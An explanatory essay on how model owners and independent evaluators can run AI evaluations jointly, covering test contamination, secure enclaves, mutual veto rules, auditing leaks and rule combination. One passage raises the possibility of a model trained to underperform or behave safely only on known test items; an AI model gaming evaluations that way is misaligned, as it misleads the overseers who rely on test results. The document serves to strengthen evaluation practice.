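# Mutual veto and shared rules in AI evaluations run jointly by independent organisations

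## Why two organisations would govern one evaluation together

An AI evaluation is a test of a trained model. Someone writes inputs (prompts), runs them through the model and scores the outputs to find out, for example, how well it writes code or whether it will help a user make a weapon. AI developers routinely test their own models. Governments, customers and researchers also want results from people who did not build the model, so another organisation gets involved.

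The model owner holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and the code that runs them. The evaluator, the independent organisation that tests the model, usually holds the secret prompts. Each would lose something valuable if the other took a copy. Mutual veto and shared rules still let them run the test together. Nothing runs on either side's material until that side has approved it, and both accept the same conditions on what may run and what may leave.

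In the running example, a model owner has a model with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Each is stored as 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model is a 140-gigabyte file. The evaluator has 1,000 secret prompts. If each is 300 words long, the whole test is about two megabytes of text, small enough to email.

### What each side has to lose

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe what each side keeps secret. The owner mainly protects the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, by an estimate they cite, and which a thief could use to cause harm. Owners also keep the model's internal design and training methods secret because competitors would copy them. The evaluator protects its prompts, partly because prompts about cyberattacks or weapons can themselves be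 dangerous, but mainly because a test loses its value once the test-taker has seen it. The evaluator may also need to hide its scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the official emissions test so precisely that their software could recognise it and change the car's behaviour.

Most outside testing runs through an API, an interface on the model owner's servers that takes a prompt and returns the model's answer. The weights stay on those servers, but all 1,000 prompts arrive there in plain text, and the evaluator has only the owner's word that nobody keeps them. If the evaluator instead tests a copy of the 140-gigabyte file on its own machines, the prompts stay private, but the owner cannot take the copy back. This doesn't matter if the weights are already public, but owners of proprietary models refuse. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double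 Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to keep its test secret.

### What happens when test questions leak

Developers train models on enormous quantities of text, and if that text includes a test question, the model may simply recall the answer. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without bad faith. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 papers that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For 90 of them, about 42%, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms let OpenAI train on what users typed. The terms for the API ruled this out. Through the website, these researchers gave OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). The survey could not establish whether OpenAI trained on any of them. Balloccu and colleagues doubt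 that a developer could filter out such material even if it tried, because researchers wrap test questions in instructions and often alter the wording.

How much a leaked test set raises a model's score depends on how many copies of it are in the training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models scored near the uncontaminated baseline. At about 100, scores jumped to the ceiling. The gains vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, because the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. The largest model had 344 million parameters, about two hundred times fewer than the model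 in the running example, so the thresholds may well not carry over.

Much larger models show the effect too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four public base models (models before their later tuning for conversation) and 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and counted how many other questions from the same test it reproduced with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the coding problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, including a typing error in one of them. Its average over the 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four at 85.17, but fell to the lowest, 68.55, when every leaked item was marked wrong. The lower figure is a lower bound, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them, but two of the other models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points under the same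 scoring. Hidden grading rules may also leak. By an automatic judge's count, a different model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

Contamination can inflate scores without changing how models rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on original test questions and again on paraphrases of them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method does detect real leakage, since models deliberately trained on the test set gained an extra 18.7 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording over the paraphrases. If every model has seen the questions, every score rises and the order stays the same. But the 47 models date from the generation of Llama 2 and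 Llama 3, and in Xiao and Cheng's simulation the order starts to change once some models gain about 16 points more than others. The gap between ERNIE and its cleaner rivals is close to that, though on a different measure. An evaluator who has to judge whether a model is safe to release also needs an accurate absolute score, which contamination distorts even when it affects every competitor.

A developer can also benefit from test material without copying a single question. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models. They tuned three copies of one model on training mixes in which 0%, 30% and 70% of the data came from the site. On a separate set of prompts from the same source, the win rate against a reference model rose from 23.5% with the 0% mix to 49.9% with the 70% mix, while the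 score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. (Most of the team work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, though the experiment can be judged on its own merits.) Where a test measures danger, a developer may instead be tempted to lower its model's score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer trains its model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on the known test items.

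### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues put the conflict into set notation. Let $I_M$ be everything the model owner knows or holds, and $I_E$ the same for the evaluator. Within $I_M$ lies a private set $P_M$, which the owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and a set $R_E$, which the evaluator requires from the owner in order to do its work. Within $I_E$ lie the evaluator's private set $P_E$ and the set $R_M$ that the owner requires. A privacy problem exists if either side requires something that the other wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if this holds in both directions:

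$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

"Information" here includes access to things such as models and datasets, as well as assurances. In the running example, the weights belong to both $P_M$ and $R_E$. A joint computation is worth attempting because the evaluator can test the model's answers by using the weights in a calculation, without reading them.

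The other half of the condition is less obvious, because an owner does not need the prompts themselves. It wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and is not, for example, using its queries to reconstruct part of the model. The easy way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the prompts. If the owner could check the evaluator's conduct another way, much of the conflict would disappear.

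Some people would rather the evaluator had no secrets, because a hidden test might be a bad one and outsiders cannot tell. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes that an auditor check the quality of private test questions. Another reason is that owners know their models best. After the evaluator METR had audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped more if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an owner can help by giving the evaluator more access and information, and that independence may be worth some rediscovery of what the owner already knew.

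Organisations that evaluate a model together usually trust each other only partly. Neither expects the other to sabotage the test, because the model's owner wants a result that outsiders will believe and the evaluator wants a result at all. But each suspects that the other may learn more than they agreed. For example, logged prompts might end up in later training data, or a line of code might copy out slightly more than it should. Cryptographers work with a related idea, the semi-honest participant, which runs the agreed program faithfully but may study everything it sees. Partial trust is slightly more wary, since a party might also slip something into the program before anyone agrees to it, so somebody has to read the code.

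### Escrow, contract or joint control

The two sides could bring in an escrow organisation, a third party that both trust. It receives the weights and the prompts, runs the test on its own machines, reports the score and deletes everything. This needs no new technology, and the escrow organisation can vouch for the whole process to each side because it sees all of it. But the weights have left the owner's premises, which is what the owner wanted to avoid. A single break-in would expose both the weights and the prompts, and deletion is hard to prove. Bucknall and colleagues expect owners to resist ceding that much control, and somebody would also have to make sure that the escrow organisation is unbiased.

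Under a contract, the model's owner keeps the weights and accepts limits on how it uses the test data. The terms for *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, are fairly typical. The test is available only to model operators that can guarantee they will use the private inputs and outputs only for the evaluation, keep them only in transient operating logs, and not train on them or inspect them by hand.

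ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle-like reasoning tests, requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests. It acknowledges that limited leakage is still possible over time, so it calls the test set it sends to commercial APIs "Semi-Private". As a further defence, it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. It reserves a fully private set, which has 120 tasks in the version that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes, for its own competition and tests the leading commercial models on the semi-private one.

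Contracts also require both sides to agree to the terms. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with a 30-day data retention policy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under that policy, but said it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions. However, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores for another Anthropic model in July 2026. Outside testing still rests mostly on voluntary agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that an owner who dislikes the evaluator's terms can decline without penalty.

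Under joint control, the two sides send the weights and the prompts in encrypted form to a computing environment that neither can look into and that runs only what both have approved. They then rely less on promises about what people will do with material they have seen. Rajore and colleagues built an early platform, TRUCE, that offers this alongside the older arrangements and requires both the model owner and the test data owner to agree to a run. Cryptography alone can also keep both sides' material secret, without special hardware, but it is slow. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Rajore and colleagues measured 12.3 seconds per test item, compared with 0.054 seconds on protected hardware.

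### The parts of a jointly controlled test

The protected hardware is a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment whose memory the chip encrypts so even the machine's operator cannot read it. Cloud companies rent out machines with secure enclaves, including some with the graphics processors that language models need. The hardware produces a signed report, called an attestation, of which software the enclave is running. Each party checks this report before sending anything in.

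To start the test, the evaluator submits a computation request, which specifies the code to run, its inputs, and who receives the results. In the running example, the request might be to put the 1,000 prompts to the model, score the answers with a particular program, and send both parties the percentage of unsafe answers. Under a mutual veto, a request runs only if every party whose assets it involves has approved it. An asset is anything a party wants to keep from the other, which can include weights, prompts, scoring code, and the model's answers. This request involves both parties' assets, so either can stop it by refusing or not replying.

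The shared ruleset is the set of conditions that all parties have accepted on what may run, on which assets, how often, and who receives which results. The last two conditions matter because they can prevent selective reporting. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. At the time, the site let some providers choose which scores to publish. A rule that allows one run and sends the result to both sides would prevent this.

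The evaluator has to write code for a model it cannot see, so the owner supplies a mock asset, which is a fake with the same format as the secret one. Here, the mock is a fake model that takes in text and returns text in the right form. The evaluator debugs its code against the mock, and the real weights are used only after both sides have approved the request. Trask and colleagues call this kind of test a double-blind evaluation, because the model owner does not see the prompts and the evaluator does not see the weights. AI developers and outside evaluators tried it in 2024 with a small, openly available model and in 2026 with a commercial one.

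## What a two-party veto guarantees in theory

### The approval rule

Call the model owner A and the evaluator B, and let $r$ be a computation request. Let $a(r)$ equal 1 if A has approved the request and 0 if A has refused it or has not answered. Define $b(r)$ the same way for B. The mutual veto is then

$$r \text{ runs} \;\Longrightarrow\; a(r) = 1 \ \text{ and }\ b(r) = 1$$

The arrow points only one way. If a request ran, both parties had approved it. If both approve a request, it may still never run, because whoever hosts the secure enclave can switch it off. So the veto can prevent unapproved runs, but it can't ensure that anything runs at all. Engineers would say that it offers safety but not availability. ("Safety" here means that nothing unapproved happens to anyone's assets. It has nothing to do with whether the model is dangerous.)

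If the evaluator edits a line of the code after the owner has approved, that makes a new request, which nobody has approved yet.

Computer scientists have recommended rules like this for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for protecting data on shared machines. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is better than a lock needing one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, and a thief who fools one keyholder still can't get in. They credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this matters for computers. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

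Another of their principles explains why the rule counts silence as a refusal. If a mechanism grants access only on explicit permission, a bug will usually lock out somebody who should have got in, and that person will complain. If it grants access to everyone except those on a list, a bug will usually let the wrong person in, and nobody may notice.

Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and altering of information. A mutual veto makes denial of use easy, but their definition doesn't count a veto as a violation. They treat a denial as unauthorised only if it goes against the wishes of whoever controls the information, and the party refusing controls some of it. However, their definition assumes a single controller. If the owner won't answer for six months, an evaluator loses the use of its prompts for that time, even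 if nobody broke a rule.

The rule also protects only the parties to it. If the owner and the evaluator both like a test that is far too easy, they can approve it, and the public that reads the score cannot veto it.

### Votes among two parties and among five

With two voters, a majority is two, so a majority vote and a unanimous vote always give the same result. (A rule that let a 1–1 tie pass would let each party approve its own requests, which is no protection.) Adding a vote to a two-party veto therefore can't change what runs, but it can add information. If three people on each side read the code and record a vote, and the evaluator's reviewers split 2–1, the owner may want to know what the third reviewer saw, even though the request still passes.

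With five parties, majority rule and a mutual veto can produce different outcomes. Suppose a government institute, a university laboratory and a second evaluator with its own prompts join the original pair. One party proposes a request that returns the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The owner objects because these would help a competitor copy the model. If the other four vote in favour, majority rule allows the request despite the owner's objection, whereas a veto would let the owner block it.

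The owner therefore needs a veto that no majority can override. Write $x_i(r) = 1$ if party $i$ has approved. The general rule is

$$r \text{ runs} \;\Longrightarrow\; x_i(r) = 1 \ \text{ for every party } i \text{ whose assets } r \text{ touches}$$

The group can still vote on other matters, such as whose test goes first, as long as the vote cannot override an owner's veto. It could also give all five parties a veto over everything, which would protect the owner just as well but would let the university block a test that involves none of its assets.

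The parties still have to agree on what "touches" means. The model's answers come from both the weights and the prompts, so the owner and the first evaluator each have a claim on them. The second evaluator has a claim only if the request uses its prompts.

### How often two reviewers get it wrong

The rule ensures that two parties approved a request, but not that they were right to approve it. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of harmful requests, such as one with a buried line that copies fragments of the weights into the results, and wrongly refuses 10% of sound requests. These rates are illustrative, and experiments on code reviewers and on unanimous juries are a better guide to real ones.

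If two reviewers look independently, both miss the harmful line with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, so 9% of harmful requests get through. Both approve a sound request with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the pair blocks 19% of sound requests. The same calculation works for other rules:

| Who must approve | Harmful requests that run | Sound requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
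| Two out of two | 9% | 19% |
| Five out of five | 0.2% | 41% |
| Any three out of five | 16% | 0.9% |

Majority rule among five reviewers almost never blocks sound requests, but it lets through nearly twice as many harmful ones as two reviewers with a veto each. Requiring all five to approve stops nearly all harmful requests but also blocks four in ten sound ones.

The 9% figure is probably too optimistic for a joint evaluation, because it holds only if both reviewers are looking for the same thing. The two people who launch a nuclear weapon both want to avoid a mistaken launch, but the owner and the evaluator are protecting different assets. The evaluator's reviewer has little reason to hunt for a line that leaks weights, and if the evaluator wrote that line on purpose, its approval is worthless as a check. That leaves only the owner's reviewer, and 30% of such lines get through. Requiring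 both approvals stops the evaluator from acting alone, but it doesn't make the owner's reviewer more careful.

Errors can also overlap when both sides do look. If the two reviewers' misses have correlation $\rho$, both miss with probability $0.09 + 0.21\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, which might arise if both relied on the same software to scan the code, that probability is 19.5%. With a correlation of 1, the second reviewer adds nothing and the probability is 30% again.

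Wrong refusals accumulate over a project. If a test takes ten requests in a row and each has an 81% chance of passing, all ten pass at the first attempt about 12% of the time ($0.81^{10} \approx 0.12$), compared with 35% with one reviewer. But the evaluator can usually fix a wrong refusal by explaining the suspicious line and resubmitting the request. If the second review were independent of the first, only 3.6% of sound requests would fail twice, and all ten would pass within two attempts each about 69% of the time.

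Resubmission helps an attacker too. A harmful request with a 9% chance of approval per attempt has a 61% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Real reviewers remember what they have refused, so the true figure should be lower. It would still be sensible to limit the number of attempts and show reviewers what has changed, because a leak can't be undone.

Whether a second reviewer is worth having depends on how much worse a leak is than a delay. If 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a second reviewer who really looks for the harm stops another 10.5 harmful ones on average and wrongly blocks another 85.5 sound ones. The reviewer is worth having if running a harmful request does more than about eight times as much damage as blocking a sound one. That is obviously true when the weights at risk are worth tens of millions of dollars, but it may not be for a request that returns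 a single percentage and can't do much damage if it goes wrong.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

A refusal looks like the one response that can't reveal anything. It can, if the reason for refusing lies in the secret itself.

Suppose the model owner asks to run a program that counts how many of the 1,000 secret prompts mention nerve agents. If none do, the evaluator sees no harm and approves. If 40 do, the evaluator refuses because it doesn't want the owner to know what the test is about. But the owner can work out this reasoning, so it learns from the refusal that the test covers nerve agents.

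Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim analysed the problem for databases in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). They consider an auditor, a program that receives questions about secret data and refuses any whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose an individual value. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give Nissim's example of how this goes wrong. A database holds three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor refuses.

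The user knows that three numbers adding up to 15 have an average of 5, so the largest is at least 5. If the largest were more than 5, say 7, the answer would have been harmless, because the user would not know which number was the 7 or how the other two split the remaining 8. If it were exactly 5, all three would have to be 5, and the answer would reveal them all. The user can therefore infer from the auditor's refusal that all three numbers are 5, which is exactly what the answer would have revealed.

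In another of Shmatikov's examples, a refusal reveals a number only when combined with a later answer. Each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal a number to within about 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and is refused. This can happen only if both are near 0 or both are near 100, since any other sum would leave a wider range of possible values for each. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number can't be near 100, so it must be near 0, and the third must be between 49 and 50. An auditor that tracks only the answers it has given will miss this.

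The remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* is to base the decision only on the questions so far and their answers, which the user already knows. The user could then predict every refusal without asking, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example of the three numbers, the auditor would refuse to give the maximum after giving the sum, whatever the numbers were, because some set of numbers consistent with that sum would be exposed. The slides for *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* apply the same rule to a system that estimates how confident an observer has become about a secret, such as someone's age. The system checks whether the limit on that confidence would be broken for any possible secret, without using the actual one. According to the slides, exact tracking becomes impractical when there are many possible secrets and complicated sequences of questions.

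The drawback is that the auditor refuses in every case, even though three equal numbers are only one of infinitely many possibilities when the sum is 15. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an alternative in which the auditor works out everything that each refusal reveals, adds that to what the user has learned from the answers, and judges the next question against the total. This requires solving a series of optimisation problems, which is feasible for sums and maximums over a table of numbers, but it's hard to see how to do it for arbitrary code run on a language model.

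In a joint evaluation, the evaluator could refuse every request that sorts its prompts by topic, whether or not any of them concern nerve agents. A more general solution is to give the review to people who see only the code and the mock assets, so their refusals can't reveal what the prompts contain. But these reviewers also can't spot a harm that depends on the prompts' contents, so someone with access to the prompts has to write good general rules beforehand.

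A yes or no carries at most one bit of information on average, and the evaluator's two megabytes of prompts are about 16 million bits, so nobody will steal a whole test through refusals. But a refusal can reveal a single fact, such as the topic of a secret test, and that may be what the other side most wants to know.

### Who gets the result first

Suppose both parties approved the test, it ran, and the model gave unsafe answers to 38% of the prompts. Under the shared ruleset, both parties receive this figure, but the owner would rather nobody did. Cryptographers call a joint computation fair if both parties get the result or neither does. They have known since the 1980s that two parties who only exchange messages can't generally achieve this, because one of them will learn the result first and can then stop sending.

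Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved it for about the simplest joint computation there is. Two parties who can't see each other want to toss a coin by exchanging messages. Each ends up with a bit, 0 or 1, and if both are honest the bits should match. If one party quits halfway, the other still outputs something, and that bit should still be random. Cleve showed that it can't be perfectly random. Let the protocol have $r$ rounds, and let the honest parties' bits match with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. Then one of the parties has a way of cheating that shifts the other's bit away from 50–50 by at least

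$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4r + 1}$$

If honest parties always agree, $\varepsilon$ is ½ and the shift is at least $1/(8r+2)$, or about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds. More rounds reduce this minimum but never to zero, and getting it below one in a million would take about 125,000 rounds. The protocol that Cleve described allows a larger shift, which shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{r}$.

The proof considers what each party would output if the other quit at a given moment. Before any messages, these fallback bits are independent, so they match only by chance. By the end they match with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$, so at least one message must have made a match more likely. A cheat can behave honestly up to that message, look at its own fallback bit, and quit either just before or just after sending the message, depending on which is more likely to leave the other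 party with the bit the cheat wants. Cleve defines $4r + 1$ such strategies and shows that their average effect is at least the amount in the formula, so at least one of them achieves it. The cheat needs no special computing power, because it only has to run the honest program and choose when to quit.

The impossibility of a fair coin toss also matters for outputs such as safety scores, because it rules out a general method for two parties to compute every function fairly. If they had such a method, they could each put in a random bit and compute whether the bits match, which would be a fair coin toss. Some particular functions can still be computed fairly.

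Secure hardware can help if it has a trustworthy clock. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) shows that Cleve's limit still applies to chips that provide enclaves and attestation but have no such clock. If both parties have a chip with one, they can compute any function with a slightly weaker form of fairness, in which a cheat who gets the result at round $t$ can't stop the other party from getting it by round $2t$.

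The protocol works by shrinking the deadline for releasing a result. The two enclaves exchange the inputs over an encrypted channel and compute the result, but neither shows it to its owner. Each is set to release it at a distant round, such as round 1,024. The enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, and each one that arrives halves the recipient's deadline, to 512, then 256 and so on. If the model owner cuts the connection when its own enclave is due to release at round 64, the evaluator's enclave will release by round 128. In the formal version the first deadline is $2^\lambda$ rounds away, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the cryptography. With $\lambda$ at 128, a party that disconnects at the very start leaves both sides waiting practically forever. This counts as fair because neither gets the result, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs a score.

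Joint evaluations typically use one enclave, and Pass and colleagues prove that general fairness is again impossible when only one party has a clocked chip. Nothing can make the party without a chip wait. If its program says to hold the result until round 500, it can run the program forward to round 500 immediately. The proof starts with a protocol for exchanging signatures on a contract and removes the last message. Fairness implies that the shortened protocol must still work, so the proof removes the message before that, and so on until none are left. The two parties would then be exchanging signatures without communicating, which is impossible.

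They do find that one clocked chip is enough for a fair coin toss, and the method is useful for evaluations. The enclave sits on one party's machine. It tosses the coin and sends the outcome to the distant party in round 3, but shows it to the machine's operator only in round 4. If nothing arrives by the end of round 3, the distant party tosses its own coin. The operator can block the message, but has to decide whether to do so before knowing the outcome.

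If the model owner hosts the enclave, and the enclave delivers the score in the same order, to the evaluator first and to the owner a moment later, the owner can still cut the connection and be the only one to get the score. This isn't fair in the cryptographers' sense. Making the enclave wait for a receipt from the evaluator doesn't help, because the evaluator could take the score and never send the receipt. But the owner would have to cut the connection before seeing the score, so it can no longer suppress bad scores and let good ones through, which is most of what an evaluator has to fear. The owner also can't hide that it cut the connection. The evaluator can announce that a test both sides approved was run and that the score never arrived, and readers will draw their own conclusions. Organisations that evaluate a model together have reputations and contracts, which cryptographers usually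 leave out of their models.

### What a veto is worth in a negotiation

So far the parties have been judging whether requests are sound or harmful, but often they will want different things. Political scientists have studied this situation in parliaments and coalitions, where a law changes only if several actors all agree. George Tsebelis calls these actors veto players in his 2002 book *Veto Players*. He argues that a proposal passes only if every veto player prefers it to what happens otherwise, so fewer proposals can pass when there are more veto players or when their wishes are further apart.

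The detail of the results can be rated on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no test, 2 means both sides get one overall percentage, and 10 means the evaluator gets every answer in full. In this example, the owner would like 2, the evaluator would like 8, and each prefers points closer to its favourite. If the alternative is no test, the owner will accept anything between 0 and 4, because those points are all closer to 2 than 0 is. The evaluator will accept anything above 0, so they can agree on any point between 0 and 4.

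The outcome depends on who writes the request. If the owner writes it and the evaluator can only accept or reject it, the owner proposes 2 and gets what it wanted. If the evaluator writes it, the evaluator can ask for just under 4. A third party with a veto can lower that limit. For example, a company that licensed training data to the owner and would like 1 will accept nothing above 2, so the most the evaluator can get is just under 2.

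Changing a standing agreement is harder still. Suppose the shared ruleset already allows results at level 3 and stays in force unless both sides agree to change it. The owner would accept only a move down and the evaluator only a move up, so nothing changes. The same is true if the agreed level is anywhere between 2 and 8. This protects the evaluator from an owner that wants to backtrack. But if the model turns out to have an alarming new ability that only full answers would show, the evaluator can't get those answers without offering something in return.

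The veto also favours whichever party loses less by walking away. When testing is voluntary, an owner that refuses can still release its model, while the evaluator has nothing to publish, so the evaluator's veto is weaker in practice despite being formally equal. If a regulator allowed release only after a test, the same approval rule would favour the evaluator. Each week of delay would cost the owner sales, and the evaluator could use its veto to ask for more than the test needs.

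The most direct remedy is to change what a refusal leads to. A deadline helps, but its effect depends on how silence is treated. If silence counted as approval after ten days, requests would move faster, but an owner's weights might be used without review if its only reviewer was ill. Recording silence publicly as a refusal keeps the weights just as safe and makes stalling embarrassing. However, a record of refusals can also reveal information, as the three fives did, so it should probably give counts but not reasons.

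James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock suggested a more thorough answer in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a book about how people would choose a constitution. They weigh two drawbacks of any voting rule. One is the harm a decision can do to people who voted against it, which falls to zero if everyone must agree. The other is the time and bargaining needed to reach a decision, which rise steeply as a rule approaches unanimity, because each person whose consent is essential can hold out for a better deal. They conclude that people might sensibly insist on unanimity when they choose the rules, and then unanimously choose rules that let everyday decisions pass with less. An owner and an evaluator could do the same by agreeing once, with a full veto each, that any request that returns only an overall percentage and runs no more than once a month may go ahead without fresh approval from either side.

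## How shared rules are written, combined and changed

### What a ruleset contains

If an owner and an evaluator let routine requests go ahead without fresh approval, they need to write rules precise enough for software to identify those requests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in which researchers attached input, output and runtime policies to the code they submitted. An input policy sets which assets the code may use. An output policy sets what may leave the enclave, who receives it and how often. A runtime policy sets the conditions of the run, such as when it may start and on what hardware.

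The trial used PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In an example from OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, a researcher attaches two policies to a piece of code. One restricts the code to a single named asset, and the other lets it run only once. Neither policy checks what the code does with the asset, so code that obeys both could still return the entire prompt set. OpenMined therefore intends data owners to review the code manually as well.

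The policies put into practice an older framework called structured transparency. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the term for any arrangement that enforces a chosen standard of who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. They divide the problem into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as a postal service carries a sealed envelope. In the running example, the enclave uses the prompts but the owner can't read them.
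- Output privacy prevents the recipient of a result from working backwards to the inputs. The letter's author achieves this by leaving sensitive details out.
- Input verification lets the recipient check where the inputs came from, as a signature does. The evaluator needs to know that the enclave loaded the agreed model and not a safer one.
- Output verification lets the recipient check that the agreed process produced the result. For the letter, a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with it.
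- Flow governance settles who may change the arrangement. The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination.

Verification and privacy often conflict. For example, the easiest way for an owner to prove which model it supplied is to hand over the weights. The owner can instead publish a digital fingerprint, a short number computed from the weights file that does not reveal the weights. In practice, any change to the file changes the number, so the enclave can check that the file it receives matches the fingerprint.

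Flow governance matters most for a mutual veto, because without it one party could remove the other four protections. For example, if the owner could edit the output policy on its own, it could add itself to the list of recipients of the model's answers. The framework doesn't specify what the rules should be. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues point out that the people who design a flow of information may have quite different aims from the people it affects.

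### How two sets of rules combine

The owner and the evaluator will each arrive with their own rules. Let $S_A$ be the set of requests that the owner's rules permit and $S_B$ the set that the evaluator's rules permit. The requests that may run are those in both sets:

$$S_A \cap S_B$$

For example, the owner might permit requests that return an overall percentage or a percentage for each topic, while the evaluator permits an overall percentage or a full list of answers. The overall percentage is the only result both permit. Any prohibition is enough to block a request, so adding a rule or a party can shrink the set of permitted requests but never enlarge it.

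Software engineers have standard ways to combine rules from several sources. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a standard language for writing rules about who may access what. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson list its four standard combining methods as permit-overrides, deny-overrides, first-applicable and only-one-applicable. Under deny-overrides, a single refusal blocks a request, however many policies permit it. Permit-overrides needs only one permission, so each party could approve requests that the other had refused. First-applicable uses the first policy on the list that gives an answer, so the order of the list would favour one side.

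Deny-overrides looks like a mutual veto, but it treats silence differently. A policy can return more than a permission or a refusal. A newer OASIS draft lists four possible answers, which are Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (the software couldn't work out an answer) and NotApplicable (the policy doesn't cover this request). If the owner's policy permits a request and the evaluator's policy doesn't cover it, deny-overrides lets the request through:

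| Owner's policy | Evaluator's policy | Permit-overrides | Deny-overrides | Mutual veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Permit | Deny | Runs | Blocked | Blocked |
| Permit | NotApplicable | Runs | Runs | Blocked |
| NotApplicable | NotApplicable | No decision | No decision | Blocked |

The gap matters because an evaluator can't foresee every request when it writes its rules. ITU (2013), the United Nations telecommunications agency's edition of the same standard, also includes a method called deny-unless-permit, which turns any answer other than a permission into a refusal. Two parties can get a true mutual veto by applying deny-unless-permit to each side's own rules, then combining the two answers with deny-overrides.

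Deployed systems already give prohibitions priority over permissions. Spacelift, a company whose software manages cloud infrastructure, evaluates each policy separately and then combines the results. If one policy allows a user to log in and another forbids it, the user can't log in.

Organisations can agree on a rule written in ordinary English and still interpret it differently. The XACML standard defines its methods for combining rules in English. Ramli and colleagues warn that this leads to ambiguity and misinterpretation, so they wrote a mathematical version. An owner and an evaluator who sign rules written in English should probably also sign the code that enforces them, and agree whether the text or the code prevails if the two differ.

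### Data with two owners

Since the owner and the evaluator both have a claim on the model's answers, the answers need to carry both sides' rules. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, worked out how to do this for programs whose users distrust one another. Each piece of data has a label that lists its owners and, for each owner $o$, the set $R_o$ of readers that this owner allows. The data may go only to readers whom every owner allows:

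$$\text{readers} = \bigcap_{o} R_o$$

If one owner allows Ann and Bob, and another allows Bob and Carol, only Bob may read the data. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the owners of both, with all their restrictions.

An owner may relax its own part of a label, for instance by adding a reader, but can't relax anyone else's. Anyone handling the data may make the label stricter, since that can't leak anything.

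Myers and Liskov illustrate this with a medical study. Researchers analyse patient data with a statistics package that uses its supplier's private database. The researchers allow themselves and the supplier to read the patient data, while the supplier allows only itself to read the database. The results draw on both, so at first only the supplier may read them. The supplier then lifts its restriction on the results so that the researchers can read them, but keeps the database private.

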